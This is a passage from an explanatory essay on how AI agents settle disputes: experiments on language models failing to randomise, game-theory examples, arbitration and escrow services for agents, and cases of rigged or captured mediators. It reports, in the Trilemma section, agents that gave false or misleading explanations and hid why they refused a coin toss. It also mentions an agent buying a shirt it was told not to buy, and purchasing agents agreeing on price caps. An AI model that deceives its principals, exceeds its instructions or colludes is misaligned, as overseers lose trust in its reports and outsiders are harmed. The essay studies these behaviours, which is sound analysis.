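Foster asked each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, for example J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. The test used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and had no opponent or prize. Each choice took place in a new conversation. Foster also varied the letters and their order so that a model's bias toward one letter would cancel out in the totals.

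With unequal odds, models that reasoned before answering almost always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 960 of their replies. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, when it should have done so about 166 times. With equal odds, most models favoured the letter named in the instruction.

| Model | Chose the named letter when told 50% | Average error without a tool | Average error with a tool |
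|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.5% | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.8% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.0% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 76.7% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 89.6% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Gemini chose the named letter 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list and 67% when it came second, so its choice depended on the order even though its overall rate of 50.8% was close to fair.

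A language model can fail as a coin even though it picks each word at random from a probability distribution, because it must give the final letter exactly the requested probability. When a model answers immediately, the probability it gives each letter depends partly on biases unrelated to the requested odds. In Foster's game experiment, for instance, Qwen chose a move 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F.

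When the model reasons first, chance affects the wording of the reasoning but rarely its conclusion, which is usually to choose the more likely letter. Reasoning therefore raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 points. About two thirds of Gemma's replies included the outcome of an imaginary random draw, yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter when the odds were unequal. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more common, doesn't solve the problem either, because it pushes choices towards 50% whatever odds the instruction gives.

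The tool in the last column returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models used it almost every time and nearly always applied a correct rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. The remaining errors were about as large as random draws would produce in samples of this size.

Suppose an operator settling the dispute over the loading bay skipped the tool and asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the first van with probability 1/2. If Luna behaved as it did in the experiment, the first van would average about 8 and the second about 4, instead of 6 each.

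Agents that tried to randomise for themselves could do even worse. In the version of the game where two waiting vans get nothing, each van insists with probability 3/4 in the mixed equilibrium, so they crash 56% of the time. If both agents instead always chose the more likely move, they would crash every time.

### Knowing when to use a random number

In a game, an agent also has to work out which odds to use. Foster tested this with a form of Matching Pennies in which the first player wants the moves to match. With a base prize of $10, one version had these payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

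| | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| First plays top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| First plays bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, the first player chooses "top" only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes it tempting. If it chose "top" more often, the second player would do best to play "right" every time. The large prize should instead lead the second player to play "left" only one time in eight.

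Without the tool, all six models chose "top" at least 95% of the time in this version. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time. An opponent that expects "top" can play "right" and earn nearly $20, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

Foster read 48 replies by Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. All of them worked out equilibrium odds, a few with mistakes, but each then gave a reason for picking one move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one".

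Giving the models a random number generator helped, but some often did not use it. Foster estimated how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff by studying some of a model's choices and then playing against the rest.

| Model | Used the tool when the prizes were uneven | Opponent's extra payoff without the tool | Opponent's extra payoff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
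| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

When the models had the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna could have been due to chance, but the other four models remained exploitable. Nemotron usually drew a number but still played "left" far too often as the second player. A company that learned these habits from one agent might also be able to exploit other agents running on the same model.

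In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) made randomising easier by drawing a random move for the model, which only had to decide whether to play it. Two players each had seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, each player raced one unused horse, and the owner of the faster horse won a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium of this game.

Yang tested five models from early 2025. The weaker ones mostly ignored the random horse. The stronger ones used it mainly when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. Against weaker opponents they chose their own horses and usually won. That was sensible, because random play only breaks even on average, even against a predictable opponent.

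Foster recommends giving an agent both the odds and the random number generator when the right odds are known. CoopEval went further and made the draw for the models. Agents that use a correlation device don't have to randomise either, but the loser still has to accept the result.

### Refusing the toss

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, created a dispute in which losing would have serious consequences. They simulated a company's chat workspace, where AI agents assigned work on behalf of four employees and their manager. Two tasks each needed one data scientist, and the team had two, Alice and Carol. One of them would have to work with Bob, an engineer. Both had told colleagues in confidence that they refused to work with him because he had harassed them.

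Their agents learned this from private messages and had instructions not to reveal it. Both usually claimed the task without Bob, and the agent chairing the discussion pressed them for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading explanations.

Only 16 of the 70 runs with open-weight models ended with both tasks staffed. Of the 65 runs in which both agents wanted the same task, 11 did. All five agents in a run used the same model, so Alice's and Carol's agents faced the same problem with the same abilities, like the two evenly matched vans at the bay.

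A coin toss took place in only two of 80 runs with a stricter confidentiality instruction, though it would seem an obvious way to settle the dispute. Someone mentioned tossing a coin or drawing lots in 11 of the runs. In one of the two tosses, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the chair announced that Alice had won, but Carol's claim to the same task stayed in place and the other task remained unstaffed. In the other, with Kimi K3, Carol's agent had said publicly that it would abide by a toss. It lost and took the task with Bob.

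More often, an agent refused the coin toss and hid its reason. In another Kimi K3 run, Carol's agent objected publicly that a toss would reopen a decision already made, but privately reasoned that a toss carried a 50% chance of "the forbidden pairing". An agent using GLM-5.3 complained that a toss in front of everyone "decides nothing".

The prospect of a coin toss could also push an agent into revealing the secret. In a run with no confidentiality instruction, Carol's agent had decided not to mention that the obstacle was a colleague, but revealed it after concluding that disclosure would do much less harm than the toss.

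Taraz and colleagues present these runs as illustrations and draw no conclusions from them about how often agents refuse lotteries. They also told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else, which may have made a coin toss less appealing.

### When one outcome is unacceptable

The refusals make sense if an agent thinks its user would rather leave the dispute unresolved than lose. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each side, no decision is worth 0, and losing is worth −L. A fair toss is then worth

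(1 − L)/2

on average, so an agent should refuse if L is greater than 1. In the simulation, Alice and Carol felt strongly enough to consider leaving the company, so an agent could reasonably treat L as large.

Even when L is smaller, the loser may not honour the toss. If L is 0.5, each agent's expected payoff from the toss is 0.25, so both have reason to agree to it. But the loser then gets −0.5 by honouring the result and 0 by keeping its claim. At the loading bay, by contrast, the loser would still rather yield than crash.

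Insisting is a dominant strategy for both agents here. If the other side insists, yielding means working with Bob, which is worse than no decision. If the other side yields, insisting gets the agent the better task. Any advice to yield therefore fails the obedience test, as advice to cooperate did in the prisoner's dilemma. An arbitrator could enforce the result of a coin toss, but neither agent would agree to the arbitration in advance if L is greater than 1.

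The people who refused the smaller prize in the Istanbul experiment gave up money, whereas Alice's and Carol's agents were protecting their users from something worse than a deadlock. A lottery would have given the two women equal chances, but one of them would have had to work with a man who had harassed her. The agents were arguably right to refuse it, though not to give false explanations.

A dispute like this needs a new option, such as moving Bob to other work. Taraz and colleagues searched 88 runs with one model and found four in which the two agents stopped competing and left the matter to the manager. In two of those four, each agent had first told the other that it had a private reason, without revealing it.

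An operator could add a similar step by asking each agent, before any draw, whether its user can accept every possible result. The operator would need a way to discourage false objections, because an agent could object just to get the better task. In the simulation, agents faced no penalty for a deadlock. A real manager would eventually have to assign someone to work with Bob or change the plan, and agents that expected this might bargain differently.

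The evidence on refusal comes from a single scenario with unusually high stakes. Agents deciding who unloads first would probably accept a coin toss more readily, but *Trilemma* doesn't test that.

### Taking turns

In a repeated dispute where both agents can tolerate either result, they can take turns. Experiments usually study this with Battle of the Sexes, a game in which players earn something only if they choose the same option. If a match pays one player 10 and the other 7, perfect alternation gives each an average of 8.5 per round.

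In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a simple program that switched options every round. GPT-4 failed to alternate and kept choosing its preferred option, whichever prompts and payoffs the researchers tried. With prizes of 10 and 7, the two would match only every other round, so GPT-4 would average 5 per round and its partner 3.5.

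*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 coordinated significantly better when researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This method requires no change to the rules and no third party, so it would be easy to add to an agent's instructions.

Later studies have mostly measured how often models choose the same option, which is easier than sharing fairly. If two agents always choose the first agent's favourite, they match every time, but the first always gets 10 and the second 7. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar gap in Q-learning agents, which scored well on some fairness measures but failed to take turns.

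Models have struggled even to choose the same option. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on high-stakes scenarios. In those modelled on Battle of the Sexes, two agents that couldn't communicate matched 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected if each had tossed its own coin.

Repetition helps some models coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents played ten rounds and could see what had happened in earlier rounds. By the end, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while those using Llama 3.1 mostly failed to.

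In a follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), each agent could send one message before every move, but this didn't reliably help. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often over ten rounds. With messages, it improved only slightly and stayed at a lower level. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The results varied widely between runs, but they are consistent with the dining philosophers results, where one round of messages barely reduced deadlock and three rounds eliminated it. Agents may need to reply to each other before they can agree on a plan.

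Foster's experiment suggests that newer models can at least produce an alternating sequence. In one test, models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier choices. When told to choose each letter with probability 1/2, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, although fair tosses would produce an equal split only about a quarter of the time.

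Regular switching and equal division make the models bad at imitating a coin, but rotation requires both. A model running the loading bay might therefore share the slots evenly if it kept a record. But the companies could predict its choices, so a company could send its most valuable loads when its own turn was due. A published rota, which a short program can apply, would be equally predictable but easier to check.

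In Foster's test, though, the model filled in a sequence alone. Taking turns with a rival also requires giving up the preferred option every other round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which look only at the current round will generally fail to cooperate when cooperation depends on future rewards. Rotation in Battle of the Sexes is less demanding, because breaking the rota lowers an agent's payoff in the current round. The agents mainly need to agree on a rota and who starts, and an operator can give them both pieces of information.

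### Correlated choices without a device

Copies of a model reason alike, so their choices might fit together even without a shared signal. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a way to describe joint play that allows for both correlation and mistakes. They loosen the obedience test so that, for each move a and alternative b,

Σ p(a, s) · [u(b, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ γ(a),

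where γ(a) is a tolerance for how much an agent could gain by switching from a. If two vans at the bay always yielded, for example, each could gain 2 by insisting, so the tolerance would have to be at least 2. Many sets of odds can pass the loosened test, and the method selects the one that spreads probability most evenly over the joint moves. With every tolerance at zero, this is an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

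Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in twelve games with two moves per player. They chose the tolerances that best fitted each pair's results, then compared the fit with that of a standard model in which agents make mistakes independently. The new method reduced the average error by 3.0% for pairs of AI agents and by 57% for pairs of people in earlier experiments.

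The small improvement for AI agents doesn't show that they were coordinating. Each model made its decision in a separate request, with no shared signal and no history, and the researchers paired some of the decisions only afterwards. The new method also has four adjustable tolerances in these games, while the standard model has one parameter, and Zhao and colleagues compared the two on the same data they used for fitting.

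Their larger games include a clearer case of agreement without a device. In one game with three moves per player, pairs made up of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini chose the same joint move 98% to 99% of the time. Each agent could find that move alone because it was the game's only Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The loading bay has two such equilibria, so this would not work there.

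## Systems in use: who operates them and how they are captured

Agents that can't count on reasoning their way to the same plan need someone to run a device for them. By late 2026 several organisations offered to settle disputes involving AI agents, or planned to. Most of these services handle payment disputes, in which an agent has bought something or done some work and the two sides disagree about whether money should change hands. The services are more like arbitrators than coin flips, and would usually be too slow to decide which of two vans should unload first.

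### What companies can use now

The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit founded in 1926, runs a service that uses a language model to draft rulings. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service handles commercial and construction cases with two parties and only written evidence. The model summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summaries, and the model drafts an award. A human arbitrator can change or rewrite the draft before signing it, and the parties see only the final version.

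Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a party pays $2,500 to bring a claim, including the human arbitrator's fee, and the same amount to bring a counterclaim. The association's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) sets filing fees for ordinary cases at $950 for claims under $75,000 and $7,925 for claims between $1 million and $10 million, not including the arbitrator's pay. Both sides have to agree to use the AI service, but a court can then enforce the award against a party that has changed its mind. Either side has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical errors or miscalculations. The American Arbitration Association explains that a broader appeal, over serious errors of law or clearly wrong findings of fact, is possible only if both parties have agreed to it.

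If both sides use their full time, the written submissions alone take 40 business days. The rules also give the operator a lot of control. The AI system picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, though a party can object and get a replacement. Only the association may interpret the rules, and the parties agree not to hold it liable or call its staff as witnesses. Such protections are common in arbitration, but they make it hard for a company to investigate a suspicion that the model favoured its opponent.

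The association also helped launch the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. A seller puts a small file with a link to the terms of sale at a standard address on its website. Before paying, the buyer's agent fetches the terms and checks them against a published hash. The payment record then includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove what they were. The protocol only supplies evidence for whoever decides a dispute and does not make the agreement enforceable, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

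Anyone can adopt the Legal Context Protocol for free. A steering committee governs it, and the American Arbitration Association has no seat on it, according to the association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*. A draft specification in the protocol's *Level 4* lets sellers name an arbitration service, an escrow system or another way of handling complaints, but doesn't require them to. If the seller names none, the buyer would have to negotiate or go to court.

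A reliable record can also hurt the party whose agent made the mistake. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, imagines a manufacturer whose purchasing agent accepts a very unfavourable liability clause in 12,000 transactions over a weekend. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices, which may count as approving the terms. The protocol would prove that the clause was there, but not whether the agent had authority to accept it.

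Google's Agent Payments Protocol leaves a similar gap. It uses signed records, called mandates, of what a user authorised and what an agent bought. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the limits of the task.

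Even a complete chain of records would not determine who should bear the loss. According to the Legal Context Protocol's draft website, Google's protocol leaves dispute resolution to others, so the user has to complain to the retailer, the payment service or the agent's provider. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents to keep records of what they do for users but, as Fortune points out, would not expressly require evidence connecting different companies' systems.

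An escrow contract can hold the money while the parties argue. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is free code for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. Circle itself issues one tied to the dollar. The buyer pays into a smart contract and names an address for refunds. During a fixed waiting period, an arbiter can return the money to that address but can't send it anywhere else. If there is no refund, the seller can withdraw the money when the period ends. A seller that wants the money sooner can agree to pay the arbiter a fee.

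These limits prevent the arbiter from taking the money directly, but not from abusing refunds. Circle warns that a malicious arbiter could buy goods through a secret account, receive them and then approve its own refund. It could also sell refunds to other buyers. A buyer who has received $100 of goods gains by paying any bribe below $100 for a full refund. The contract provides no way to appeal the arbiter's decision.

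### Plans and proposals

In October 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a project for Arc, the company's blockchain network. AI jurors or arbitrators would join human arbitrators in assessing disputed work by AI agents and deciding whether to release payment. Allaire did not present it as a live service, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). According to Arc's *Agentic economy*, developers can already copy a sample application that combines the Refund Protocol with an AI check of the work, but they would have to run it themselves.

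| System | Status in late 2026 | Who operates it | Who pays | What binds the parties | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Live | American Arbitration Association | Party that files, unless the award shifts the cost | Their agreement, which courts enforce | Clerical errors only, unless both agreed to more |
| Legal Context Protocol | Published standard | Each seller hosts its own terms | Free to adopt | Contract law | Depends on the terms |
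| Agent Payments Protocol | Published standard | Each company keeps its own records | Each company bears its own costs | Existing retail and payment rules | Through the retailer or payment service |
| Refund Protocol | Published code | The arbiter named in the contract | Network fees, plus the seller's fee for early withdrawal | Code that holds the money | None in the contract |
| Circle's Arc project | Planned | AI and human arbitrators | Not specified | Control over the payment | Not specified |

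Other groups want to combine the deal, the escrow and the ruling in one system. In July 2026, a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for doing this, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). On GenLayer's own blockchain, computers running different language models vote on questions that need judgment. A party that disagrees with the result can post a bond to have a larger group vote.

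Some proposals are also published as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many internet standards. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) set out machine-readable procedures for disputes between agents, in a draft due to expire in April 2026. *ADRP* (2026) would have each owner sign an arbitration agreement when deploying an agent. Software would settle disputes it can decide by calculation, and arbitrators would handle those that need judgment. In the April version, a company called SwarmSync publishes the list of approved human and AI arbitrators. Whoever controls such a list has considerable influence over the rulings, even without deciding any case.

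AI agents may have had few disputes so far. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reported in March that Circle and the payments company Stripe were building for a market that did not yet exist. These services therefore have little track record. The best evidence of how an operator can go wrong comes from older systems that do similar jobs.

### Choosing the rule

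An operator that writes the rules may be able to favor one side without breaking them, since both vans can have reason to obey even a heavily weighted coin. In commerce, the stronger party can often choose the operator. Many US credit card contracts once sent disputes to the National Arbitration Forum, a private firm. In 2007 the campaign group Public Citizen found that businesses had won 94% of the California cases in which the firm appointed an arbitrator. That figure doesn't prove bias, because many were debt cases in which the customer owed the money or never replied. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the firm, alleging that it had concealed financial ties to the debt-collection industry. Within days the firm agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to stop taking new consumer cases.

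The firm's incentives would have been a problem even without those ties. A bank with thousands of cases could take its business elsewhere if it kept losing, while a typical customer had only one case and no choice of firm. AI agents could face the same imbalance. If a seller's published terms name the arbitrator and a buyer's agent accepts the terms automatically, arbitrators will compete to please sellers.

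### Rigging the draw

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for US state lotteries. He also wrote software for the machines that picked the numbers. The software worked normally except on three dates in the year, when it produced numbers Tipton could predict if the draw fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time.

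In December 2010, a ticket that Tipton had bought won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. A trust in Belize tried to claim the prize through a lawyer, but lottery officials refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 they released shop video of the buyer, and colleagues recognised Tipton. Investigators later linked Tipton to rigged draws in four other states, the earliest in 2005. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

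An outside firm had audited the machine, but investigators concluded that someone installed the rogue code after the audit. A test of the published numbers would probably have missed the fraud too, because nearly all the draws were honest. A rule about the winner's identity exposed it. A lottery for loading slots would need a similar rule so that companies could check whether the operator's friends keep winning the most valuable slots.

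### Reading and reordering other people's moves

On a blockchain, whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their order and can often read them first, and this power can be worth a lot of money. Suppose an automated exchange holds 100 A tokens and 100 B tokens, and sets its prices so that the two amounts always multiply to 10,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who puts in 10 A tokens receives 9.09 B tokens.

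Now suppose the block's producer sees this order and puts two of its own around it.

1. The producer puts in 10 A tokens and receives 9.09 B tokens.
2. The trader puts in 10 A tokens and receives only 7.58 B tokens, because the first trade has raised the price.
3. The producer sells its 9.09 B tokens for 11.80 A tokens.

The producer gains 1.80 A tokens, and the trader receives 17% less than it otherwise would have. Every transaction is valid under the exchange's rules, and the producer's profit comes entirely from controlling their order. Traders can limit this loss by setting the lowest amount they will accept, but the producer can still push them down to that amount.

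On Ethereum, most block producers now sell this control. Specialist firms assemble blocks and bid for the producer to choose theirs. A go-between called a relay hides each block's contents until the producer has committed to it. In April 2023, according to US prosecutors, two brothers sent a relay a false signature, which led it to release a block's contents early. They allegedly used the information to take about $25 million from automated traders that were trying to profit from other people's orders. The brothers denied fraud, and their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. The episode shows that a software flaw can make a mediator leak secrets even if its operator is honest.

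Some operators sell priority openly. Since April 2025 the Arbitrum network has auctioned an express lane in one-minute slots, delaying everyone else's transactions by a fifth of a second. If the loading bay's operator auctioned the right to go first, each van would bid up to 6, because going first is worth 6 more than yielding. If both vans value going first equally, the winner pays 6 and keeps 3, which is also what the loser gets. A van could get 3 without any device by always yielding, so the operator captures the entire benefit of the coin toss.

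The victim of a secret sale loses just as much, and the sale is harder to detect. A van would pay up to 3 to turn a fair toss into a certain win, and its rival would lose 3 on average. In an open auction, both vans at least know what they are paying for, and the revenue could go to a fund they share.

### Helping members at outsiders' expense

RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on leases and occupancy, and that its recommendations helped them align their rents. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but some used a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that its customers were free to set their own prices.

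An example shows why advice alone can raise rents. Suppose two landlords each own 20 flats and can charge $1,000 or $1,100 a month per flat. If both charge $1,000, each lets all 20. If both charge $1,100, each lets 19. If only one charges $1,100, it lets just 16, because tenants go to its rival. The table gives each landlord's monthly income.

| | Second charges $1,000 | Second charges $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
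| First charges $1,000 | $20,000, $20,000 | $20,000, $17,600 |
| First charges $1,100 | $17,600, $20,000 | $20,900, $20,900 |

Neither landlord gains by raising its rent alone. But if both already charge $1,100, neither gains by cutting its rent alone, so both rents are equilibria. A device that recommends $1,100 to both landlords moves them from the lower rent to the higher one without threats or payments. Together, the landlords gain $1,800 a month. The remaining 38 tenants pay a total of $3,800 more a month, and two households have to look for housing elsewhere.

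The obedience test doesn't detect this harm because it counts only the payoffs of agents that receive advice. The device is fair between the landlords, and both would probably praise it. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in flats whose landlords used it. The estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

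In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict the data RealPage's software can use as a mediator and the recommendations it can make. The software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and could train on private data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would also change features that aligned prices or limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no admission of wrongdoing.

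AI agents could reach similar arrangements without a firm like RealPage. *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several companies' purchasing agents agree on the most they will pay a supplier. Each agent would be seeking the lowest price for its owner, but the owners could face an antitrust investigation.

### How many draws an audit needs

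A company that suspects a biased coin can compare its record of wins with the announced odds. Suppose it wants an honest coin to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time (the significance level) and a crooked one to be caught 80% of the time (the power). If the favoured van really wins with probability p, the number of draws n must satisfy approximately

√n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5).

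The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, allowing for bias in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a 60/40 coin, the right side is (0.98 + 0.41)/0.1, or about 13.9, so n is about 194. The last column below is n times the victim's average loss per draw at the bay, 6 × (p − 0.5).

| True odds | Draws needed | Victim's loss over those draws |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | about 194 | about 120 |
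| 55/45 | about 780 | about 230 |
| 51/49 | about 19,600 | about 1,200 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of draws the audit needs but only halves the loss per draw, so a patient cheat can take more in total by using a smaller bias before the audit detects it. With one draw a day, the audit needs more than six months to detect a 60/40 coin and more than two years to detect a 55/45 coin. Companies that check after every draw and stop at the first suspicious result will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time, so they should fix the number of draws in advance or use a stricter threshold.

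Companies can detect a biased operator after fewer draws each if they pool their records. If an operator gives one company a 60% chance of winning each draw against any of nine rivals, the rivals need only about 22 draws each to reach the 194 required. But competitors may be reluctant to share their results, and sharing could make it easier for them to collude.

Pooling does little to expose an operator that cheats rarely. Suppose it rigs only the ten most valuable draws in every thousand. The favoured company's overall share of wins rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take about 78,000 draws to detect. Tipton likewise rigged only a few valuable draws. An audit should therefore look at the most valuable draws separately, and examine the program and the owners of the winning entries.

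### Keeping an operator honest

Publishing the odds is the easiest remedy, and auditors can't test a draw without them. Companies can also refuse a device if its published odds favour a rival. But accurate odds don't show whether the operator has leaked one side's advice, and they don't protect people who aren't using the device.

An outside auditor can look for leaks and hidden code, but the Hot Lotto case shows that one inspection before launch isn't enough. The auditor also needs to check later that the approved program is still the one running, which secure hardware can partly automate. Surprise inspections are more effective if the operator has money at stake. Suppose the auditor inspects 1% of draws at random and an inspection would reveal a rigged draw. A bribe of 3 is then unprofitable if the operator would lose a deposit of more than 300. But someone has to pay the auditor, and an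 auditor that the operator hires and can dismiss may not inspect carefully. An auditor with access to confidential reports could also leak them.

Rival operators give companies an alternative, but both vans have to use the same coin at any one time. If each followed a different operator's independent toss, they would crash a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. The companies also need a fair way to choose the operator. With three candidates, each company could veto one, which would always leave at least one that neither had rejected. This avoids the problem with the National Arbitration Forum, where customers had no say in the choice. However, using several operators would slow the growth of each one's record. If the companies split their draws equally among three operators, collecting 194 draws from any one of them would take three times as long.

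Joint governance gives the companies a say in the rules and in who runs the device, but it takes time and can end in deadlock. If ten members must all approve a change, and each independently does so with probability 90%, the change passes only 35% of the time. State lotteries jointly ran the association that employed Tipton, which shows that shared control doesn't stop a dishonest insider when members leave the technical work to one person. Shared control also doesn't protect outsiders. A board of only landlords would have had little reason to object to higher rents. Tenants, or a regulator acting for them, would have needed a seat or at least access to the data.

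The right to leave protects a company only if it has a better alternative. If the Chicken vans abandoned their coin for the mixed equilibrium, each would average 5.4. A van that wins the toss with probability w averages 3 + 6w, so it gains by leaving once w falls below 40%. An operator can therefore cut a van's share of wins from 50% to 40% without driving it away. If both vans get nothing when both wait, each averages 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium. A van that loses every toss still gets 3, so the threat to leave does not protect it.

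A fair rival operator would make that threat more credible, but the favoured van has no reason to agree to a switch. The companies should therefore settle the right to change operators before either knows which of them the current operator favours. Contracts can also make exit less useful. If a contract already requires arbitration by the American Arbitration Association, a company that refuses the AI service still goes to one of the association's ordinary procedures. People outside the arrangement can't use exit at all. The tenants were never RealPage's customers, and the landlords who were its customers had little reason to leave.
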